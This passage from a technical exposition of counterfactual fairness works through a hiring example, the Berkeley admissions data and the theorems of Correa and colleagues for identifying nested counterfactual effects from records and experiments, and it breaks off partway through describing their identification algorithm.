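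The same design would work for hiring. Researchers would take real applications from members of a0 and change whatever reveals the group, so that the employer believes they come from a1. The success rate would be P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}} | a0), the nested term in Ctf-DE. Half of the altered applications would succeed in model 1, and none in model 2. The hierarchy theorem still holds, because these are third-rung data. Experiments with invented résumés do not provide such data and come closer to measuring a controlled direct effect.

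The design assumes that the experimenter controls how the employer learns the applicant's group. Changing a name is easy, but a school or a club may also reveal the group. Raghavan and Bareinboim consider this assumption more defensible when the application process is highly standardised.

They also give a test for what is possible with ideal equipment. The experimenter lists the counterfactual variables in question together with their counterfactual ancestors, which are roughly all the variables that influence them, each under the interventions that matter to it. The distribution is realizable exactly when no variable appears in the list under two different conditions. The test gives these results for the quantities discussed so far:

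- P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}} | a0) passes, because it needs the qualification only under a0 and the decision only under a1.
- P(Y_{a1} | a0, Y=0), the chance that a rejected applicant would have got the job as a member of a1, fails because it needs two decisions about one person.
- The path-specific term Y(a0, M1(a0), M2(a0, M1(a1))) fails because it needs the same person's education twice.

The 2026 paper shows that, without assumptions about the form of the functions, an analyst cannot use data that pass the test to calculate the exact value of a quantity that fails it, whatever the diagram.

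Passing the test does not make an experiment feasible. To find P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}} | a1), the experimenter would have to make everyone who influenced a person's qualifications see her as a member of the other group, while the employer still saw her as a member of her own. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, which uses realizability to decide which actions a learning system can try, therefore lists the required experimental capabilities as assumptions. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) applies the test to six candidate sources of information. Five are feasible trials, and the other is the probability that a person would have the outcome without the treatment but not with it. No trial can measure this probability, so a researcher can only make an assumption about it, such as that the treatment harms nobody.

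A simulation by Raghavan and Bareinboim suggests that the choice of experiment matters in practice. In the simulation, a college screens applicants with one program for admission and another for scholarships, and both may have inherited racial bias from past decisions. The college wants to know whether applicants who pass the admission screening but are denied a scholarship would still have been denied one if they had been of another race. When they trained 1,000 pairs of programs to satisfy fairness measures based on ordinary experiments, nearly half still had a true disparity above 5%. When they gave the two programs different names for the same applicant and trained on the counterfactual measure itself, nearly all the results were within that limit.

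### What the Berkeley records can refute

Experiments can still refute a counterfactual claim of fairness, even where they cannot confirm it. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, demonstrate this with the Berkeley admissions case. Here A is sex, M is the department and Y is admission. They compare two hypotheses:

- Interventional: within every department, changing applicants' sex would leave the admission rate the same.
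- Counterfactual: within every department, changing an applicant's sex would leave the decision about that applicant the same.

The counterfactual hypothesis implies the interventional one, but not the reverse. Suppose a department admits an applicant when an odd number of A, M and a fair coin U_Y equal 1. Changing the applicant's sex then reverses every decision. Because the coin is fair, the admission rate is still one half for each sex in each department, so an experiment would find no difference between the sexes. Finding a difference would refute both hypotheses, but finding none supports only the weaker, interventional one.

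The original analysis of the case, by Bickel and colleagues in 1975, compared men and women within departments and found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committee. That comparison can mislead if something unrecorded, such as the applicant's state of residence, affects both the choice of department and the decision. Bhadane and colleagues allow for such a factor, though not for one that affects sex. Surprisingly, the two hypotheses then have exactly the same consequences for the records. For every department m:

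max_a P(M=m, Y=1 | a) + max_a P(M=m, Y=0 | a) ≤ 1

Suppose 70% of men applied to a certain department and got in, while 60% of women applied there and were rejected. If sex made no difference to any decision, at least 70% of people would get in if they applied to that department and at least 60% would be rejected, which is impossible.

A violation would therefore be evidence of unfairness. If the inequality holds, the data could have come from either a fair process or an unfair one. The researchers used data from Berkeley's six largest departments and drew a million sets of probabilities that were plausible given those data. All of them satisfied the inequality. The researchers call the fairness of the admissions "undecidable" from these records, which is more cautious than the 1975 conclusion.

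### Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity

If a third-rung criterion were equivalent to a first-rung one, records would be enough to check it, and none of these difficulties would matter. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness has such an equivalent. Under this criterion, a prediction about a person would have the same distribution if she belonged to another group. They offer a proof of each direction of the equivalence.

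The proof that counterfactual fairness implies parity assumes that the background factors have the same distribution in both groups. Changing the attribute doesn't change anybody's prediction, so under this assumption the average prediction must be the same in both groups. Without the assumption, the result can fail. In the hiring example, an employer who hires everyone from region Z=1 and nobody else satisfies counterfactual fairness, because changing a person's group does not change her region, but hires 75% of a1 and 25% of a0. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) makes the same point about predictions based on variables that precede the attribute.

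The other direction is more sharply disputed. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity and treat its output as the estimate of a person's background factors. A new predictor returns this estimate. Since changing the group does not change the estimate, they conclude that the new predictor is counterfactually fair. They stress that they are free to choose the causal model.

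Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, objects that this treats a mathematical construction as though it were a real cause. In Silva's counterexample, the qualification M is a score with a normal distribution in each group, and the predictor is the number of standard deviations a person is above or below her group's average. These standardised scores have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. A person would keep her standardised score in the other group if the correlation between M_{a0} and M_{a1} were 1. If it were 0.5, someone one standard deviation above the average in a0 would, on average, be only half a standard deviation above the average in a1. No experiment can reveal this correlation, because no one's score can be observed in both groups.

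Silva is right that the question that matters for discrimination is what would happen to real people under the actual process. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction shows only that someone can write down a model in which a given predictor would be fair.

The two criteria coincide under strong assumptions. Kusner and colleagues had already discussed the case where the score is a fixed multiple of A plus a personal term e that is the same whichever group the person is in. An analyst can then calculate e from A and M. If e is also independent of A, a prediction based on e alone satisfies both criteria. But Silva points out that a model in which each person has a different e for each group can give the same results in every experiment, and in that model the prediction may be unfair.

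## Unnesting and the two factorisation theorems, step by step

An analyst can compute Ctf-DE from the records in the hiring example but not in the two coin models. To see why, we take the nested term apart using three theorems by Correa and colleagues, applied in order. The counterfactual unnesting theorem removes the nesting, ancestral set factorisation fixes the direct causes of every variable, and counterfactual factorisation splits the result into a product. The theorems are numbered differently in the 2021 paper and the revised report of August 2024, so they are easiest to look up by name.

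The derivation starts from P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}}=y, A=a), the probability that a person belongs to group a and that the decision would be y if the employer treated her as a member of a1 but she had the qualification she would have as a member of a0. Dividing by P(a) gives the conditional probability that appears in Ctf-DE. In the hiring example, with y=1 and a=a0, the joint probability will turn out to be 0.225 and the conditional probability 0.45.

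### Removing the nesting

Every person has exactly one value of M_{a0}, so we can sort people by that value. For someone whose M_{a0} is m, setting M to M_{a0} and setting M to the constant m are the same intervention. Her nested decision Y_{a1, M_{a0}} is therefore the same as Y_{a1,m}. Adding up over the possible values of m gives the first line:

P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}}=y, A=a) = Σ_m P(Y_{a1,m}=y, M_{a0}=m, A=a)

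This is the counterfactual unnesting theorem, and the sorting is its complete proof. It needs no causal diagram and no assumption about hidden common causes. The general version covers any of what Correa and colleagues call natural interventions, which replace a variable's function with one of that variable's own potential responses.

Of the 2,000 applicants, 1,000 belong to a0, and 750 of those lack the qualification. Under the hiring example's functions, an employer who treated all 1,000 as members of a1 would hire 255 of the 750 unqualified applicants and 195 of the 250 qualified ones. The two terms of the sum are therefore 255/2,000 = 0.1275 and 195/2,000 = 0.0975, which add to 0.225. At this stage we can calculate these terms only because we know the functions.

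The variables on the right-hand side are no longer nested, but each term still combines two worlds. Y_{a1,m} belongs to a world in which the person is in a1, and M_{a0} to one in which she is in a0. In the coin models, nobody gets the job without the qualification, so the term for m=0 is zero, leaving only the term for m=1. Among members of a0, the probability that Y_{a1,1} and M_{a0} are both 1 is 1/2 in model 1 and 0 in model 2. The models differed by the same amount before the unnesting, so the first step has not made the quantity any easier to determine from data.

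The 2021 version of the theorem contains only the equation. The 2024 revision adds the converse that, for mediators that affect the outcome, the nested term is identified only if every term of the sum is identified. This is not obvious, since a sum might be identified even when several of its terms are not.

The proof excludes that possibility by adding an extra digit. It starts with two models that produce the same data but have different values for the term with M_{a0}=m. It then gives the outcome, or a variable between the mediator and the outcome, a random digit that is 0 half the time when the mediator equals m and hardly ever otherwise. The two modified models still produce the same data as each other, but the probability of decision y together with digit 0 now comes almost entirely from the term for m, so the totals differ as well. Because the digit gives a variable more possible values,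 the proof establishes the converse for models in general but not for models in which every variable must be binary.

### Deeper nests

When a term has several layers of nesting, we apply the theorem once per layer, starting from the inside. Take the earlier example with education M1 and employment history M2. The effect along A → M2 → Y required the decision Y(a0, M1(a0), M2(a1, M1(a0))). We first sort people by M1(a0), whose value we call m1. It appears twice in the expression, and m1 replaces it in both places:

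P(Y(a0, M1(a0), M2(a1, M1(a0)))=y) = Σ_{m1} P(Y(a0, m1, M2(a1, m1))=y, M1(a0)=m1)

One layer is left. Sorting people by M2(a1, m1), with value m2, removes it:

= Σ_{m1,m2} P(Y(a0, m1, m2)=y, M2(a1, m1)=m2, M1(a0)=m1)

The effect along A → M1 → M2 → Y required Y(a0, M1(a0), M2(a0, M1(a1))), in which the person's education has two different values. We now need a separate symbol for each of them, m1 for M1(a0) and n1 for M1(a1). The result is:

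Σ_{m1,n1,m2} P(Y(a0, m1, m2)=y, M2(a0, n1)=m2, M1(a0)=m1, M1(a1)=n1)

Unnesting works just as well here, but the last two entries concern the same person's education in both groups. Later steps can separate them from Y and M2 but not from each other, which reflects Pearl's observation that nobody can compute this effect from observational data.

### Adding the missing causes

The sum over m involves decision, qualification and group, but not region, which affects all three. The second step adds any missing variables. To do this, Correa and colleagues extend the idea of an ancestor to counterfactuals.

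In an ordinary diagram, the ancestors of a variable are all the variables that affect it, directly or through others. An intervention can remove some of these ancestors, because a variable held constant no longer passes on the influence of its own causes. The counterfactual ancestors of Y_{a1,m} are Y_{a1,m} itself and every variable that can still affect it after the intervention. Each ancestor keeps only the parts of the intervention that can affect it.

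In the hiring example, the intervention in Y_{a1,m} sets both group and qualification, so region is the only remaining influence. It is written as Z, without a subscript, because neither group nor qualification affects where people live. Region is also the only other ancestor of M_{a0} and of A. The intervention in Y_{a1} sets only the group, so the ancestors of Y_{a1} are Y_{a1} itself, M_{a1} and Z. M_{a1} is the qualification the person would have in a1, which may differ from her actual one.

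A set of counterfactual variables is ancestral if it contains all the counterfactual ancestors of its members. The set {Y_{a1,m}, M_{a0}, A} is not ancestral because Z is missing, and adding Z makes it so. In the formula, we do this by summing over the possible regions:

Σ_m P(Y_{a1,m}=y, M_{a0}=m, A=a) = Σ_{m,z} P(Y_{a1,m}=y, M_{a0}=m, A=a, Z=z)

Ancestral set factorisation then rewrites the probability on the right so that the subscript of each variable contains all of its direct causes and nothing else:

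P(Y_{a1,m}=y, M_{a0}=m, A=a, Z=z) = P(Y_{a1,m,z}=y, M_{a0,z}=m, A_z=a, Z=z)

If a direct cause is already in the subscript, it keeps its value. Otherwise it takes the value that the same line gives it elsewhere. The direct causes of the decision are group, qualification and region. The first two are already there as a1 and m, and z comes from Z=z. The qualification depends on group and region, so M_{a0} becomes M_{a0,z}. Group depends on region, so A becomes A_z, and Z stays as it is because it has no direct causes among the observed variables. (Schröder and colleagues paraphrase the theorem in a way that, read literally, would leave z out of the first two subscripts, but their calculations include it.)

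The proof relies on two properties of structural causal models:

- *Composition.* If a variable would have the value z anyway, setting it to z changes nothing else.
- *Exclusion.* Setting a variable that cannot affect another one leaves that other variable unchanged.

We start with the decision and work backwards through the diagram. Consider the people who satisfy all four conditions on the left. Their region is z, and by exclusion it would still be z if an intervention set their group and qualification. By composition, also setting their region to z leaves the decision unchanged, so Y_{a1,m} = Y_{a1,m,z} for these people. The same argument shows that M_{a0} = M_{a0,z} and A = A_z for them. The two sides of the equation therefore describe exactly the same people, which is a stronger result than equal probability.

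The value of z has to match the person's region. The earlier applicant with U_Y = 0.4 comes from region Z=0, and for her Y_{a1,0,0} and Y_{a1,0} are both 0. If we set her region to 1 instead, the threshold would rise from 0.3 to 0.5 and she would get the job.

Exclusion also removes subscripts. Suppose the diagram has no arrow from A to Y, so the employer never uses the group itself. Then Y_{a1,m} and Y_{a0,m} both equal Y_m, so changing a person's group while holding their qualification level at m would not change whether they get the job. For the same reason, Y_{a1, M_{a0}} equals Y_{a0, M_{a0}}, which is the actual decision for a member of a0. Ctf-DE must therefore be zero, as Zhang and Bareinboim proved for employers who do not use the attribute directly.

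Correa and colleagues call a probability a counterfactual factor when every variable in it has exactly its direct causes fixed. The same variable may appear more than once, as education does in the second two-mediator example. Without covariates, the two-mediator expressions above are already counterfactual factors, because unnesting has put every direct cause into the subscripts.

### Splitting the probability into a product

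Once a variable's direct causes are fixed, it varies only with its own background factors. The decision Y_{a1,m,z} therefore depends only on the background factors in the employer's function, and the qualification M_{a0,z} depends only on those in the function for M. If the two functions share no background factors, and the factors are independent of each other, then the two variables are independent, even though one has a1 in its subscript and the other has a0.

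Counterfactual factorisation applies this to the whole diagram. It splits a counterfactual factor into a product with one part for each c-component, a group of variables linked by hidden common causes. The c-components are those of the diagram after removing all variables that do not appear in the factor. The probabilities of the parts multiply because variables in different c-components share no background factors. Variables in the same c-component may share some, so they stay together. Two versions of one variable, such as M1(a0) and M1(a1), always stay together because the same function and background factors produce both.

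In the hiring example, each variable is its own c-component, and the factor splits completely:

P(Y_{a1,m,z}=y) · P(M_{a0,z}=m) · P(A_z=a) · P(Z=z)

Hidden common causes would keep some of these parts together. The table shows the product for several links, each added to the arrows of the hiring example.

| Hidden common causes between | Product inside the sum over m and z |
|---|---|
| no variables | P(Y_{a1,m,z}=y) · P(M_{a0,z}=m) · P(A_z=a) · P(Z=z) |
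| Z and A | P(Y_{a1,m,z}=y) · P(M_{a0,z}=m) · P(A_z=a, Z=z) |
| A and M | P(Y_{a1,m,z}=y) · P(M_{a0,z}=m, A_z=a) · P(Z=z) |
| A and Y | P(Y_{a1,m,z}=y, A_z=a) · P(M_{a0,z}=m) · P(Z=z) |
| M and Y | P(Y_{a1,m,z}=y, M_{a0,z}=m) · P(A_z=a) · P(Z=z) |
| A and M, and also A and Y | P(Y_{a1,m,z}=y, M_{a0,z}=m, A_z=a) · P(Z=z) |

The last row describes the coin models, except that they have no region. Group, qualification and decision form a single c-component there, so the third step does not split the three-variable probability. Schröder and colleagues cover most of these cases for the related term P(Y_{a0} | a), along with further combinations of links to A. They exclude hidden common causes of M and Y, such as parents' education.

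Splitting the probability does not make the problem any harder, because we can also work back from the whole to each part. Arrange the variables in causal order: Z, A, M, Y. To recover the part for the qualification, divide the probability of everything up to and including M by the probability of everything before it:

P(M_{a0,z}=m) = P(M_{a0,z}=m, A_z=a, Z=z) / P(A_z=a, Z=z)

For a c-component with several variables, the part is the product of one such ratio per variable. So if data determined the whole counterfactual factor, they would determine each of its parts too. Correa and colleagues conclude that the whole factor is unidentified if any one part is. The extra-digit argument then extends this to the sum over m and z. We can therefore find out what can be computed by checking each part separately. The most troublesome parts are the inconsistent factors, in which one variable has two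 different values.

### The formula without hidden common causes

When each part contains a single variable, ordinary records are enough. Take P(M_{a0,z}=m), the probability of qualification m if an intervention puts everyone in group a0 and region z. Without hidden common causes, the background factors for the qualification have the same distribution among people who actually are in group a0 and region z as among everyone else. The share of these people with qualification m is therefore the probability we want, so P(M_{a0,z}=m) = P(m | a0, z). In the same way, P(Y_{a1,m,z}=y) = P(y | a1, m, z) and P(A_z=a) = P(a | z). Putting these into the product gives:

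P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}}=y, A=a) = Σ_{m,z} P(y | a1, m, z) · P(m | a0, z) · P(a | z) · P(z)

This is the product for the observed variables, P(y | a, m, z) · P(m | a, z) · P(a | z) · P(z), except that the decision depends on group a1 and the qualification on group a0, regardless of the person's actual group.

To restrict the probability to members of group a, we divide both sides by P(a). Since P(a | z) · P(z) / P(a) equals P(z | a), we get:

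P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}}=y | a) = Σ_{m,z} P(y | a1, m, z) · P(m | a0, z) · P(z | a)

The records must contain some members of a1 for every qualification and region that occur in a0, or the first probability has no value.

For a=a0, the formula has a simple interpretation. P(m | a0, z) · P(z | a0) is the share of a0 applicants who have qualification m and come from region z. We take the applicants from a0 as they are and give each of them the hiring rate of a1 applicants with the same qualification from the same region. These are the four products for the hiring example, with y=1:

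| Z | M | P(Y=1 \| a1, m, z) | P(m \| a0, z) | P(a0 \| z) | P(z) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.0900 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.0525 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.0375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.0450 |

The products add up to 0.225. The two rows with M=0 contribute 0.1275 and the two with M=1 contribute 0.0975, the same as when we used the functions directly, but now every number comes from the records. Half of the applicants belong to a0, so the nested term is 0.225 / 0.5 = 0.45.

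The two-mediator example has a similar formula. Without covariates or hidden common causes, the probability for the path A → M2 → Y is Σ_{m1,m2} P(y | a0, m1, m2) · P(m2 | a1, m1) · P(m1 | a0). Only the factor for employment history (M2) uses a1, because the path's only arrow out of A goes to M2. For the path A → M1 → M2 → Y, the product still contains the joint probability of M1(a0) and M1(a1), and no column in the records corresponds to it.

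### The hiring gap in three parts

Ctf-IE and Ctf-SE also require P(Y_{a1} | a0), the hiring rate of a0 applicants if they belonged to a1 for every purpose. It has no nesting, so we can begin with the second step. The ancestral set is Y_{a1}, M_{a1}, A and Z, and the same argument leads to:

P(Y_{a1}=y | a0) = Σ_{m,z} P(y | a1, m, z) · P(m | a1, z) · P(z | a0)

Both the decision and the qualification now depend on a1. Summing over m leaves the hiring rate of a1 in each region, weighted by the share of a0 applicants from that region, which gives 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.82 = 0.61.

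The steps from the hiring rate of a0 to that of a1 are now complete. The employer hires 25% of a0. That would rise to 45% if the employer treated them as members of a1, and to 61% if they also had the qualifications they would have acquired in a1. The members of a1 themselves have a rate of 75%. The three effects are:

- Ctf-DE = 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20
- Ctf-IE = 0.45 − 0.61 = −0.16
- Ctf-SE = 0.61 − 0.75 = −0.14

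The gap is 0.20 − (−0.16) − (−0.14) = 0.50. (Anyone comparing this with Schröder and colleagues should use the formulas in their supplement. In the main text, the definition of the indirect effect has the same group in both subscripts, which would make the effect zero for everybody.)

We can check these numbers against the probabilities that define the example. Membership of a1 directly adds 0.2 to the chance of being hired, which is the direct effect. It also adds 0.4 to the chance of having the qualification, which in turn adds 0.4 to the chance of being hired, so membership adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 through the qualification. The rest comes from region, because members of a1 are 50 percentage points more likely to come from region Z=1. Coming from that region directly adds 0.2 to the chance of being hired and adds another 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 through the qualification, so the spurious part is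 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14.

For the natural effects, we average over the regions of all applicants instead of those of a0, replacing P(z | a) with P(z). The nested term is then 0.52. Since the hiring rate under do(a0) is 0.32, the natural direct effect is 0.52 − 0.32 = 0.20. The natural indirect effect is 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.16.

The same formulas show what the gap hides when the employer uses a different rule. The next table changes only the hiring rule and keeps the same applicants. The second rule is the one from the discussion of demographic parity. The third gives members of a1 an advantage only if they have the qualification.

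| P(Y=1 \| A, M, Z) | P(Y \| a0) | Nested term | P(Y_{a1} \| a0) | P(Y \| a1) | Ctf-DE | Ctf-IE | Ctf-SE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.4M + 0.2Z | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.20 | −0.16 | −0.14 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 − 0.3A + 0.4M + 0.2Z | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.55 | −0.30 | −0.16 | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 + 0.2M + 0.4AM + 0.2Z | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.24 | −0.16 | 0.50 |

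The second rule's penalty of 30 percentage points appears as a Ctf-DE of −0.30, although the gap is zero. The third rule has the same gap as the first but only half the direct effect, because only the quarter of a0 who have the qualification would benefit from being treated as a1. If we first give members of a0 the a1 qualifications and then change how the employer treats them, the direct effect under the third rule is 0.26 instead of 0.10. The records determine both figures, so collecting more data would not settle which one a court should use.

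### The same steps as rules of a calculus

An analyst can also reach these formulas without the three theorems. Correa and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models*, reduce the reasoning behind them to three rules, which they call the counterfactual calculus:

- *Consistency.* Among people for whom a variable would have the value x under some set of interventions, we may add an intervention that sets it to x, or remove one. This requires no diagram.
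- *Independence.* We may add a counterfactual fact to the condition of a probability, or remove one, if the diagram implies that it is irrelevant given the other facts in the condition.
- *Exclusion.* We may add or remove an intervention that cannot affect the variable in question.

Unnesting follows from consistency and ordinary probability. We first sum over the values of M_{a0}, which gives Σ_m P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}}=y, M_{a0}=m). We can then replace M_{a0} with m in the first subscript by consistency. Each application removes one layer of nesting. Ancestral set factorisation uses consistency and exclusion, and counterfactual factorisation also uses independence.

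With these rules, the derivation of the nested term for members of a0 takes five lines:

| P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}}=y \| a0) equals | Reason |
|---|---|
| Σ_{m,z} P(Y_{a1,m}=y, M_{a0}=m, Z=z \| a0) | sum over M_{a0} and Z, then consistency |
| Σ_{m,z} P(Y_{a1,m}=y, M=m, Z=z \| a0) | consistency: members of a0 already have the qualification M_{a0} |
| Σ_{m,z} P(Y_{a1,m}=y \| a0, m, z) · P(m, z \| a0) | definition of conditional probability |
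| Σ_{m,z} P(Y_{a1,m}=y \| a1, m, z) · P(m, z \| a0) | independence: given M and Z, the actual group is irrelevant to Y_{a1,m} |
| Σ_{m,z} P(y \| a1, m, z) · P(m, z \| a0) | consistency: members of a1 with qualification m already have the decision Y_{a1,m} |

The last line is the formula from before, since P(m, z | a0) is P(m | a0, z) · P(z | a0).

The fourth line depends on the diagram, and checking it requires a drawing that covers more than one world. Correa and Bareinboim construct one from the counterfactual ancestors. For this line, it contains Y_{a1,m}, A, M and Z, with the arrows that remain after the intervention. If a variable appears in several versions, a common background factor points to all of them. Each two-headed arrow also becomes a background factor, with arrows to every version of the two variables it connects. We then apply d-separation, Pearl's test of whether any path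 between two variables stays open once we know the values of certain others. The only arrow into Y_{a1,m} comes from Z. Once we know the region, no path between Y_{a1,m} and A stays open, so the fourth line is correct.

Earlier diagrams for the same purpose had a separate copy of every variable for each world, which can mislead. In the hiring example, region would appear three times, once for the actual world and once for each group. These copies are the same variable, because group does not affect region, but if we fix only one of them, a path through another may look open. The counterfactual graph in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* avoids this by merging copies that must be equal. Correa and colleagues prove that its variables are exactly the counterfactual ancestors, so an analyst can list them directly instead of drawing every world and merging the copies. Correa and Bareinboim add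 that testing independence with the older graphs could require exponentially many of them, because each graph applies to particular values of the variables. The work required by their own method grows only in proportion to the number of worlds and the size of the diagram.

The calculus is complete for identification. If a diagram and a given set of observational and experimental distributions determine a counterfactual quantity, a formula for it can be derived using the three rules and the laws of probability. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for the second rung, is a special case. For example, its rule for exchanging an observation for an intervention is an independence step followed by a consistency step.

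The potential outcome calculus in *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020) also goes beyond the do-calculus, but its diagrams represent a single intervention at a time. Correa and Bareinboim argue that this makes it less flexible, because the counterfactuals must follow certain patterns and some tasks need preparatory steps. An expression such as P(Y_{a1,m}=y, M_{a0}=m) contains two interventions that set A to different values.

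The counterfactual calculus uses some independences that cannot be tested. In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim (2025) therefore develop a version whose rules use only independences that data could in principle refute. They also compare several kinds of graphical model and find that models that allow more inferences are harder to falsify.

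## When each factor can be computed from data

Unnesting and factorisation turn the nested term into a sum of products, in which each factor covers one c-component. An analyst can compute a factor if it describes the result of a single possible experiment and the available data determine that result.

### Consistent and inconsistent factors

A part gives values to variables in two places: to the variables themselves, as in A_z=a0, and in the subscripts, as in Y_{a1,m,z}. Correa and colleagues call a part an inconsistent factor if it gives the same variable two different values. There are two ways this can happen:

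- A variable's own value clashes with a subscript. In P(Y_{a1,m,z}=y, A_z=a0), the person belongs to a0 but the employer decides about her as a member of a1.
- Two subscripts clash. In P(Y_{a1,m,z}=y, M_{a0,z}=m), the employer treats her as a member of a1, but she acquired her qualification as a member of a0.

A clash between a1 and a0 matters only when both appear in the same c-component. The product P(Y_{a1,m,z}=y) · P(M_{a0,z}=m) contains both values, but in separate factors, so an analyst can estimate the two probabilities from different people and multiply them.

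A consistent factor always reduces to a single-intervention effect. Suppose A and M have a hidden common cause, so that one factor is P(M_{a0,z}=m, A_z=a0). This factor counts only people who would be in group a0 if an intervention set their region to z. For them, setting the group to a0 as well changes nothing, so M_{a0,z} = M_z and the factor equals P(M=m, A=a0 | do(z)). The general proof repeats this step for each variable in causal order, until all of them are under the same intervention.

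In general, no collection of experiments determines an inconsistent factor. For example, the two coin models in which a third coin decides the group agree on every experiment, but the probability that M_{a0} and Y_{a1,1} are both 1 is 1/2 in one and 0 in the other. Correa and colleagues prove the general result by constructing such pairs of models for both kinds of clash.

Even when no factor is inconsistent, the analyst may lack an experiment needed to compute the effect. According to the theorem as printed, consistency is sufficient for any collection of data, but the examples and the algorithm show that this holds only if every experiment is available. In one of the paper's examples, the effect of exercise on heart disease other than through cholesterol, no factor is inconsistent, but computing the effect requires both records and an experiment on exercise.

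### One hidden common cause at a time

Ctf-DE needs the nested term among members of a0, P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}} | a0). In the hiring example, region affects everything else, so all four variables appear in the product and each part covers a complete c-component. Tian and Pearl showed that the effect for a complete c-component can be computed from records. The nested term can therefore be computed from records unless some part is inconsistent, which we can check by adding one hidden common cause at a time to the example's graph.

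By consistency, P(A_z=a0, Z=z) equals P(A=a0, Z=z), the share of applicants who belong to a0 and come from region z, so the nested term is identified.

The factor for A and M, P(M_{a0,z}=m, A_z=a0), is consistent, as shown above, and equals P(m, a0 | z). For people in a0, M_{a0} is M. It does not matter that a hidden factor influenced both their group and their qualification, because the records include both.

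If A and Y are confounded, the factor P(Y_{a1,m,z}=y, A_z=a0) is inconsistent. Suppose family connections are more common in a1, help applicants get hired and are missing from the records. The usual formula would give a0 applicants the hiring rates of a1 applicants with the same qualification and region, even though the a1 applicants tend to be better connected.

**M and Y.** The part P(Y_{a1,m,z}=y, M_{a0,z}=m) is inconsistent. Suppose parents' education helps people both acquire the qualification and get the job. The qualification is harder to acquire in a0, so qualified members of a0 may have better-educated parents than qualified members of a1. The hiring rates of a1 again do not apply to a0, even if parents' education has the same distribution in both groups.

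If we ask about members of a1 instead, the links A–M and A–Y swap roles. A hidden common cause of A and Y causes no problem, because the subscript a1 in Y_{a1,m,z} matches the person's own group. A hidden common cause of A and M does, because nobody has observed M_{a0} for a member of a1, and the factor P(M_{a0,z}=m, A_z=a1) is inconsistent. A hidden common cause of M and Y is a problem for either group, because the subscripts a0 on M and a1 on Y conflict regardless of the person's actual group.

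For the whole population, A drops out of the product because neither Y_{a1,m} nor M_{a0} depends on the group a person is actually in. If A and M have a hidden common cause, this leaves the factor P(M_{a0,z}=m), which is consistent but can't be computed from records. Members of a0 may differ from everyone else in ways that affect their qualifications, so only an experiment on A would reveal this factor. Records can therefore be enough to compute the direct effect among members of a0 but not the natural direct effect.

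The table gives the value of the nested term wherever the hiring records determine it. The value is constant within each column because the formula is the same.

| Hidden common causes between | Members of a0 | Members of a1 | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| no variables | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Z and A | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Z and M | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Z and Y | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
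| A and M | 0.45 | inconsistent | needs an experiment on A |
| A and Y | inconsistent | 0.59 | needs an experiment on A |
| M and Y | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Z and A, and also Z and Y | inconsistent | 0.59 | needs an experiment on A |
| Z and M, and also Z and Y | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |

The last two rows show that hidden causes that are harmless separately can together prevent a factor from being computed from data. If Z shares one hidden cause with A and another with Y, all three variables are in the same c-component, even though A and Y have no hidden cause in common. In general, Y must not share a c-component with A or M for members of a0, and M must not share one with A or Y for members of a1.

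In P(Y_{a1} | a0), which Ctf-IE and Ctf-SE also need, no two subscripts clash. A hidden common cause of M and Y is therefore harmless there, while one that links A to either of them is not. So each link leaves a different part of the hiring gap intact:

- With a link between A and M, the records still give a Ctf-DE of 0.20. They also give the sum of Ctf-IE and Ctf-SE, −0.30, but not how it divides.
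- With a link between M and Y, they still give a Ctf-SE of −0.14. They also give the total effect among members of a0, 0.36, but not how much of it is direct.
- With a link between A and Y, they give none of the three effects.

### A correction to a published formula

Correa and colleagues work through three of these cases, using a diagram without the arrow from Z to M. Their result for a hidden common cause of Z and Y contains a slip in both the 2021 paper and the 2024 revision. In the notation used here, they replace P(Y_{a1,m,z}=y, Z=z) with P(y, z | a1, m), but the correct expression is P(z) · P(y | a1, m, z).

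The two differ because P(y, z | a1, m) equals P(z | a1, m) · P(y | a1, m, z), where P(z | a1, m) is the distribution of regions among a1 applicants with qualification m. Setting people's group and qualification does not move them to another region, so the distribution of regions should be that of all applicants, P(z).

In the hiring example, the printed expression gives 0.21 instead of 0.225 for the joint probability of belonging to a0 and getting the job under the nested intervention. The probabilities for hired and rejected members of a0 would then add up to 0.44, when they should add up to 0.5 because half of all applicants belong to a0. The paper's conclusion that the term can be identified from records is still correct.

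### The identification algorithm

For larger diagrams, Correa and colleagues provide an algorithm. Its inputs are a diagram, a query and a list of the available data, which may include records and any number of experiments. Suppose A and M have a hidden common cause, and the analyst has the hiring records and an experiment that assigns people to groups at random. The query is the nested term for the whole population, P(Y_{a1, M_{a0}}=1). Unnesting turns it into the sum over m of P(Y_{a1,m}=1, M_{a0}=m), and the algorithm then takes these steps:

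1. It removes subscripts that have no effect, of which there are none here.
2. It looks for contradictions and repetitions. If the query required one variable to have two values under the same intervention, the answer would be 0.
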